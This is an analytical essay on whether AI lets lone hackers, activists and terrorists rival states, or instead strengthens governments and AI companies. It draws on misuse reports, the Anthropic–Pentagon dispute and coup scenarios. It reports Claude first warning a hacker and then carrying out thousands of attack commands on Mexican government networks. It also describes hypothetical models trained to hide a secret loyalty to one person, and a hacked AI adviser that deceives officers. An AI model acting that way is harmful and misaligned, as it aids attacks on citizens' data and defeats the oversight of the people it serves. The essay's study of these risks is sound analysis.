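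This is good evidence that AI can replace scarce experts when a correct answer is easy to recognise. It is weaker evidence that Church rivalled a state, because no state was competing with him. Historians have more important problems, as he says, and there are many ciphers like this one that nobody has tried to break. A British officer, George Scovell, broke another of Napoleon's ciphers by hand in 1812, during the war. Governments now use ciphers designed to resist far more computing power than anyone has, and none of the autumn's solutions is evidence that an amateur could read those.

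In November, an AI system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a quantum computing problem that experts had been working on. The conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be. They cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. A state could not have produced a better proof by spending more, so if a start-up counts as a small group, this was parity with states on a single task. But The Quantum Insider reported that the system ran on a model that Anthropic had not released, so most small groups could not have tried the same thing.

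### One hacker, fourteen organisations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. AI agents did much of the reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members, and about 140,000 records that included users' political opinions.

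The activist then combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks to build a register of people connected with one political movement, searchable by name. A security service might once have needed a whole department to compile one. The activist paid nothing for the AI, which ran for a month on access keys stolen from other customers.

Over the same period, Anthropic stopped a Russian espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known group of state hackers. The hackers planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, took email from at least eight, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. The data included over 300,000 national identity records and the registry entries of more than half a million companies, all copied from one North African government agency.

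The activist carried out about as many break-ins as the spies, but the spies chose more useful targets, such as Ukrainian officials, embassies and drone manufacturers. They spent several days figuring out how a stolen vision system for drones worked, and Russia could use that knowledge in its war. The activist could use stolen data to frighten and embarrass people, but had no army or ministry to put it to other uses.

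Some criminals took more data than the spies did. ShinyHunters is a loose collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and took the data of about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also collected login credentials for more than 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Other affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

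Anthropic concludes that AI has "leveled the playing field", and that criminals now differ from state-backed hackers mainly in what they want. The cases support this only for breaking into many badly defended organisations and copying their data. If an attacker has a 3% chance of getting into any given organisation, one who will accept any victim can try 1,000 and expect to get into about 30. A spy agency that needs one particular ministry's email starts with only a 3% chance, but it can improve its odds by working on that ministry for years, bribing an official or buying a better way in, which most small groups can't do.

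A Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to get hold of a Claude model that Anthropic had not released. It used more than a dozen approaches and stole other companies' access keys, but it never reached the model.

The other attempt was legal, made under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the security start-up Cathedral in 2026, and in October it announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software from outside suppliers. They reached salaries, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

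Cathedral had less success with Anthropic's own software. An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had tried for several days to break into it before turning to the other suppliers' products, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Washington Post story. Anthropic says the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model parameters, and that it shut them out the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, while Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post, thought the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. A hostile state could presumably have found the same weaknesses, and it would not have reported them to Anthropic.

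### One hacker and the Mexican government

A single operator compromised nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), but Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) says the attack lasted roughly a month. It also reports that the Israeli security company Gambit Security found that the hacker had used Claude to look for weaknesses, write attack code and automate the theft of tax and voter information. Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent but later complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

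Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which supports the claim that somebody misused Claude but does not confirm every alleged theft. Dataconomy reports that the state government of Jalisco denied any breach and said that only federal networks had been affected. The national electoral institute also denied being breached. The hacker therefore probably reached some federal systems, but the list of victims remains in dispute.

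Even so, the evidence for the Mexican case may be better than for the state-backed campaign it is often compared with. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic did not publish technical traces that others could look for. Check Point Research notes that investigators recovered a forensic record in the Mexican case.

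One of the main limits on small groups is that they cannot compel people to hand over information. If the reports are right, the hacker got around this limit, and only had to copy what Mexico had already compelled its taxpayers to provide. A theft like this counts as disruption because it damages a state that needs its citizens to trust it with their records.

The hacker may not have needed AI. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* says the attack exploited at least 20 security flaws, which suggests that the agencies were easy targets. Lone hackers have also embarrassed much stronger governments. American prosecutors accused Gary McKinnon of breaking into 97 military and NASA computers from London in 2001 and 2002.

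AI has probably sped up such attacks and enabled less skilled people to carry them out. Amazon's security analysts found a Russian-speaking attacker who had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries, according to Mexico Business News. Anthropic similarly judges that its cases would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. These are expert opinions, and nobody has tested how far the same attackers would have got without AI.

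### Working for the state, or nearly

It is sometimes unclear whether a small group is independent of the states it might rival. Anthropic investigated a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted about fifty organisations, and identified two of them as undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in network equipment in one month. Other agents collected public documents on subjects that interest Chinese intelligence. The hackers had built something like a small spy agency if they were working for themselves, but if the state was paying them, the case shows only that a state can hire such people cheaply.

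According to Anthropic, a single consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, probably for the state intelligence service. This work would normally take a team of software engineers, so in that sense AI gave one person the output of a government department. But the system was useless without access to the networks, which the consultant needed the state to provide.

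### Many fake people, few real readers

The main fear about AI and propaganda is that one person could run thousands of convincing fake people. Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that such personas could infiltrate communities, learn which messages work and make an opinion look more popular than it is. This is a forecast, but a few experiments suggest it is plausible, including those Puri cites, in which small models changed people's political views.

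A team from the University of Zurich tested AI personas on people who did not know the personas were AI. Its accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In a draft of the results, the team reported that the comments changed readers' minds three to six times as often as human comments usually did. The team never published the study, following an outcry over the lack of consent. The forum is also an easy place to persuade people, because they go there for counterarguments.

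Evidence from real campaigns is less impressive. Anthropic describes nine and rates each one's spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (confined to a single community on one platform) to six. These five show the range:

| Target | Who ran the campaign | What AI helped to produce | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | One person | Political tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Six continents | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
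| Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | A platform to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Bangladesh | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Central African Republic | A Russian state-aligned operation | Daily material for a radio station | 4 |

The person in Bangladesh and a group of Iranian state propaganda institutions both reached category three. That rating mainly means that the content appeared on several platforms, so it doesn't show that they were on a par. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos had reached a wider audience. The French agency's articles also attracted little visible interest, despite appearing in about 20 languages.

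AI can therefore let one person write as much as a newsroom, but it doesn't guarantee an audience. The campaigns with the widest real audiences belonged to organisations, mostly states, that already had radio stations or television channels. Even the states' results could be modest. Anthropic matched one article written for Russian state media to a published Telegram post that had about 2,000 views. Anthropic also interrupted several campaigns before they could build an audience, so some might otherwise have done better.

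Private conversations may be more effective than mass posting. Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition movement had an AI agent study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then impersonate him in chats with his contacts. They also used AI to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from their messages. Iran's security services do the same kind of work with many more people. Anthropic does not report whether the impersonation changed anyone's mind.

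### Drones and modest models

The rise in drone attacks by Mexico's drug cartels shows how quickly armed groups can adopt a technology, but it owed little to AI. Attacks grew from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022. People linked to the cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train with drones, but the rise in attacks began before those reports.

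AI could matter more in the next stage, when drones choose their own targets. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that small violent groups will not need a frontier model for this. An army worries that an autonomous weapon will miss, waste expensive equipment or kill the wrong people. Terrorists often attack undefended civilians with cheap weapons and accept mistakes that an army would not, so an open-weight model that is too crude for an army may be good enough for them.

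Fishman expects attacks of this kind within a few years. He led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now helps run a company that sells safety services to AI developers, a commercial interest he declares. His argument is only about disruption. He accepts that states have enormous advantages in developing AI, and that simple models may not be ready for a battlefield where both sides hide and use countermeasures.

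However, not all terrorists accept imprecision. Fishman himself notes that many groups calibrate their violence carefully, and a group that wants public support can lose it by killing the wrong people. The argument fits groups that want to kill anyone from a broad category of people much better than it fits groups that want public support.

Militants have so far used AI mainly for propaganda. Fortune (2025) reports that they began experimenting with it as soon as tools like ChatGPT became widely available, and increasingly use it to make realistic pictures and videos. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Open-weight models are cheap and accessible, but a weapon that relies on one may not yet be reliable.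 CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by people acting alone, but also strengthen counterterrorism agencies.

Fishman says that terrorists tend to adopt technology a little late. In 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda wasn't using social media more, and three years later al-Qaeda and its associates were adopting it in earnest. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the record so far, though a drone attack requires hardware and practice that a social media account does not.

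Anthropic found two small teams that already had the hardware and were using AI in place of software engineers. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. The cell test-fired a rocket, and within hours it asked Claude why the test had failed. A team in Russia, probably freelancers, developed software for a swarm of drones that could select and attack people without a human decision. It had got as far as testing the software in simulations and on circuit boards. Neither team is known to have produced a working weapon, while states have been building guided missiles since the 1940s.

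### Activists and historians

People trying to restrain states have also started using AI agents. In Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation dates the turning point to January 2026, when OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal AI agent, became popular. Its users can choose which model it runs on, so they depend less on any one company. The foundation then set up an "Agent Camp" to teach activists to use agents in their work.

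Gladstein says dissidents can now research, plan and build complex products in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. If that were true of all their work, a group with $10,000 could afford a thousand projects instead of one. But Gladstein is an advocate giving round numbers about a programme he helps run, so his figures are better evidence of what activists hope for than of what they have achieved.

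The governments that activists oppose can use the same tools. Anthropic found a local state security bureau in China using Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau also asked Claude where a pro-democracy march in Vancouver would gather and what route it would take. Running a model on their own devices could help activists keep their work secret, and Gladstein says that a simple chatbot could run on an iPhone by May 2026.

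Historians have made large gains with AI in work that nobody was trying to obstruct. A project led by the historian Julie Claustre trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval records from Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. Claustre told AFP that the work would have taken several decades by hand, according to The Straits Times. The system recognises 88% to 94% of characters, which is accurate enough to find the pages that mention a person or a building, so that a historian can read them in the original. A state could have paid people to copy the records by hand, but apparently none thought it worth the money.

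### The known cases and the missing ones

| Case | Who acted | Result | What a state could do | Sense of "rival" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 1809 | One person | Solved in six hours | The same | Single-task parity |
| Aaronson-Ambainis proof | A start-up | A valid proof | The same, with as good a model | Single-task parity |
| European political groups | One person | Entry to at least 14 organisations | The same, and reach harder targets | Single-task parity |
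| Anthropic's business systems | A start-up with four founders | Entry in under 12 hours | At least the same | Single-task parity |
| Mexican agencies | One person | Reported entry to nine agencies | The same | Disruption |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | No known wide audience | More, through its own broadcasters | None |
| Cartel drones | Armed groups | 260 attacks in half a year | Far more | Disruption, mostly without AI |
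| Activists' agents | Individuals and small groups | Large savings, by their own account | Use the same tools against them | None yet |

These cases are a biased sample. An AI company can see only what people do with its own models, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home does not appear in any developer's records. Even the groups Anthropic caught were becoming less dependent on it. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that work offline, and the Malian system runs on local models. Some of the other evidence comes from security companies, which have a commercial reason to make threats sound serious.

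Known cases also underrepresent careful people. Suppose 80 careless groups and 20 careful ones misuse AI, and companies detect half of the careless groups but only one in twenty of the careful ones. The public would hear about 40 careless groups and one careful one. Careful groups would be a fifth of the total but only about 2% of known cases, and they might well be the most capable.

The models in these cases were not the best available. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. People who get open-weight models as capable as Fable and Mythos may achieve more than the hackers of 2026 did.

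States also hide their successes. A spy agency that has used AI to read another government's messages has good reason to keep that secret, and it has far more experience of secrecy than a student or an activist. The known cases may therefore understate what states have done with AI even more than what small groups have done.

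## Could AI strengthen states and large companies instead?

States and the largest companies can buy far more AI than anyone else, and states already have the records, police and courts to use it with. Some writers therefore fear a despotic Leviathan, a state so strong that society cannot restrain it.

It is easier to believe that AI will strengthen states and large companies than that a small group will match a state's total output, but the strongest form of the prediction also rests on doubtful assumptions. It assumes that AI would replace soldiers and officials rather than just help them, that it would obey the ruler even against the law, and that nobody else would have AI good enough to resist. By late 2026 no state had replaced its soldiers or officials with AI. If one ever does, a few people inside a government or an AI company might be able to take over the country. They would be using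 an institution's resources, which an outside group with an AI subscription doesn't have.

### Why rulers need other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government's need for its citizens may be a more important restraint on it than elections. Citizens pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army. This gives a state reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers, and to grant soldiers rights if it wants them to serve willingly. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, who can refuse to shoot.

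AI could weaken this restraint in several ways. If AI does most of the work in an economy, taxes on AI profits will replace taxes on wages. If machines do the surveillance and fighting, a government can mistreat the communities its soldiers come from without fearing a mutiny. If AI interprets the law, fewer officials will be able to apply it leniently. Kulveit and colleagues think governments could adopt AI for these tasks without meaning to oppress anyone, because it is cheaper than clerks, it doesn't take bribes and rival states will be using it.

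Suppose that taxes on workers supply 80% of a government's revenue and taxes on AI companies supply 20%. A general strike could cost the government most of its revenue. If the shares were reversed, a strike would cost it at most 20%, and it might ignore the strikers. It could not ignore the AI companies, because they would supply most of its revenue. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments in this position to strike a deal with the AI industry, which would gain a great deal of influence over government spending.

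Carvalho also describes an extreme scenario, which he considers unlikely, in which the rich and powerful need nobody else to work, fight or invent things. They would then have a reason to dismantle public education and would gain nothing by paying for a basic income.

The best evidence for these fears comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This evidence is not conclusive, because Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found any. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. So rights can last after one of the reasons for granting them is gone, but nobody knows what would happen if all the reasons disappeared at once.

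A state could also become stronger without its rulers gaining anything. Ministers might keep signing AI-drafted laws on the advice of other AI systems until nobody in government could follow the reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a process in which people slowly lose influence over the institutions they depend on. This could happen to ministers as well as voters.

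### An agent for every citizen

Amodei thinks we should probably worry much more about established powers using AI to seize or wield power than about individuals using it to destroy things. He lists four tools that could let a ruler do without people who might refuse an order: swarms of armed drones, surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. Surveillance seems closest to ready, since it consists mostly of reading and listening.

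East Germany shows how much labour this used to take. According to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people near the end of the regime. That is about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. If each employee worked 2,000 hours a year, the Stasi's staff had about 11 hours a year for each inhabitant. If an hour of AI work cost $5, a government with $10 billion could buy 125 hours for each inhabitant.

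Those hours would not replace everything the Stasi did. Officers would still have to arrest the people an AI identified. The Stasi's informants also heard what people said in their kitchens, where an AI would need a microphone, but most people now carry one everywhere. The law may not stop a government from using what it hears. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the constitution. Until recently there was little point in doing so, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings.

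Page cites a study of China by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial recognition technology. The study also found that these purchases reduced later unrest.

Citizens might use AI to defend themselves. Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI would help them, and that they won't have it. He is partly right, since a government can run a million copies of the same good model that a dissident can download.

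AI can also help citizens watch the government. In 2016, Brazilian activists started a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and makes the results public. A few volunteers could do this because Brazil publishes the claims. Secret police don't publish their files, so Rosie's success is weak evidence that citizens could watch a dictatorship as closely as it watches them.

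### Coups from the inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed accomplices. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough, but someone still had to persuade those soldiers to take part. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same.

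A leader could get around this by openly replacing people with AI that obeys only him. Davidson and his co-authors imagine an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry because war seems close. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. Some of the robots therefore carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

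The loyalty could also be hidden. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He tells them to train the next model to serve him secretly while appearing to serve its users. That model does the same to its successor, and eventually an army buys weapons that one of these models controls. Researchers have already built models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. In early 2025, it would still have been very hard to build a secret loyalty into a major model without colleagues noticing, because it took so much technical work.

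A few executives or officials with exclusive access to the most capable models might be able to stage a coup even if the army doesn't use AI weapons. They could use the models to design weapons in secret, break into military networks or plan how to weaken the courts without quite breaking the law. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has already won the army's support.

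The likely plotters in all these stories are heads of state, generals and the leaders of AI companies. Their position is very different from that of outsiders:

| What the plotters need | Insiders | Outsiders with a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour | A share of the institution's chips | What they can afford |
| Models | Unreleased ones, perhaps without safeguards | Released ones |
| Authority | They can give orders, or supply the people who do | None |
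| Secrecy | The plot may look like their ordinary work | The developer may notice and ban them |

An insider at a large AI company could command far more AI labour than an independent small group. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 7 million people in 2025. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of that would have the equivalent of 70,000 workers, while a group with $1 million to spend would have about 100. A president and a dozen aides are also a small group, but they start with a state's powers. If they staged a coup, they would take over the state's cognitive work without having matched it themselves.

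Forethought's argument assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and in some scenarios that robots can replace soldiers. AI has since surpassed many experts in mathematics, but in 2026 AI agents still showed poor judgement when working on a research project unsupervised. Exclusive access is also hard to keep while several companies compete and open-weight models are a few months behind.

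The Forethought researchers reply that a lead of a few months could become huge once AI can do AI research by itself. There are early signs of this. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If so, a competitor four months behind is missing what used to be eight months of progress. That is a serious disadvantage, but such a lead is probably not enough to overthrow a government.

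Most of their remedies divide authority. They recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that no one person command enough machines to stage a coup. Amodei similarly fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button". A determined president might abolish such rules, but doing so unnoticed would be harder, and some people who might seize power given an easy chance would not go to that much trouble.

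### What AI companies own

Few private organisations come near a state's supply of cognitive work, but the leading AI companies come closer than most. Amodei, who runs one of them, ranks AI companies fourth among the threats of AI-enabled autocracy, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies control data centres, train the best models, know the most about using them and talk to many millions of people every day. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or look very suspicious.

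Carvalho thinks their main weapon would be to withhold their product. If AI did most of a country's office work, the companies that supplied it could cut off the country and cause something like a general strike. They could also wait until a customer depended on them and then raise the price. If a ministry replaced 10,000 clerks, who cost $500 million a year, with agents that cost $100 million, the supplier could later raise its price to nearly $500 million before rehiring clerks became cheaper. But if another company offered equally good agents for $100 million, the supplier could charge only a little more than that, depending on how hard it was to switch.

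Carvalho expects the biggest companies to merge with the state more than they fight it. Governments want AI for economic growth and to compete with China, so they may exempt AI companies from planning, energy and copyright rules, help to finance them and guard their models against spies. He calls the resulting partnership the "AI complex". In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that contract records The Intercept sued to obtain show the American military already has a close relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

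To discipline a company that won't cooperate, a government can pass laws, stop buying from it, withdraw its permits and security clearances, or seize its property. Carvalho notes that Henry Ford's car factories made bombers during the Second World War. A data centre is as hard to hide as a car factory, and it can't be moved abroad. These powers are much weaker in a small country that depends on foreign AI and has no data centres to seize.

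### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government used several of these powers against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

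On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. The court later made much the same point. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the government barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

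The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and found that Anthropic had no secret way into Claude once the government had installed it. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

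Earlier in the same case, the Washington court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

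The government had the stronger position throughout. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and as of September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That would be about seven months after the ban, too soon for Anthropic to have forced concessions by threatening to withhold Claude. But the government failed to make Anthropic drop its two limits, and by August it was discussing how to work with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

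If AI replaces soldiers and officials, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few kinds of refusal left, but it would be a poor substitute for theirs. A soldier usually knows what he has been ordered to do, whereas Anthropic had little idea how the Pentagon was using Claude and no technical way to enforce its limits, which existed only in a contract. A government also needs only one capable supplier to agree.

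### Who has gained so far?

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that digital repression increased between 2021 and 2025. The average country's score on a measure of surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation rose from 0.12 to 0.16. China and Russia became more repressive, but so did some countries that had scored low, including the United States and Italy.

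Feldstein and Joshi believe AI is a big part of the reason, because it lets security agencies search messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than people can. That is plausible, but the scores can't prove it. A government can shut down the internet without AI, and elected leaders who want more control may simply be using every tool they have.

They also describe successful resistance. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organised through social media and forced their leaders from office. In Hungary, the exposure of corruption helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. These cases show that governments with modern surveillance can still lose, but they are weak evidence for the power of small groups with AI. The protesters relied mainly on smartphones and social media, and they won because there were so many of them.

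How quickly governments adopt AI also affects who gains. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in 2023, and American defence and intelligence agencies got it only about a year later. They had a specialised version by March 2025, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply it to all three branches of government. Vetting for a Top Secret clearance took 18 months, which slowed adoption. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, was still using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests.

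An individual or a company can usually start using a new model on the day it comes out. Models are improving so fast that a year's delay in government access gives small groups a temporary advantage over many government offices. But these dates don't show how much work officials did with the models once they had access. Someone with a newer model and $10,000 may get less done than an agency with last year's model and a thousand analysts.

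### How both predictions could be right

Small groups could find it easier to disrupt states even as states become more powerful, and Amodei divides the danger roughly this way. The two predictions conflict directly only if the claim is that a small group can match a state's whole output. In that case, the state's larger budget puts the group at a major disadvantage.

Weak states might also lose control while strong ones tighten it. A government that can't collect taxes or repair its computers may be helpless against hackers and gangs with drones, while a richer one uses the same technology to watch everyone. But Feldstein and Joshi point out that falling inference costs put surveillance tools within reach of less capable governments too. The access effect helps poor states as well as small groups. In Mali, for example, one consultant engineered a phone-monitoring system, but it will not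 give the country more judges or teachers. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that is both oppressive and incapable a "paper Leviathan", and cheap AI might produce more of them.

Each danger can also make the other worse. Carvalho considers what would happen if powerful AI became so cheap that anyone could run it. The leading companies would lose much of their power to coerce others, which should help small groups. But a government afraid of homemade weapons might then restrict who could develop or use AI, restoring the approved companies' advantage. A single terrible attack might win enough public support for this. Conversely, a state that collects everything about its citizens creates a very valuable target, as the reported thefts from Mexican agencies suggest.

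Neither prediction has to come true. Small groups may remain short of data, compute and judgement, and governments may keep human officials, buy from rival suppliers and obey their courts. States also contain ministries, judges and local governments that restrain one another, which both predictions tend to leave out. In the Anthropic case, one federal court ruled against the president and another sided with the Pentagon. If a president had a million AI investigators and the courts had none, citizens would lose much of their protection, even though the state might look no stronger to its enemies abroad.
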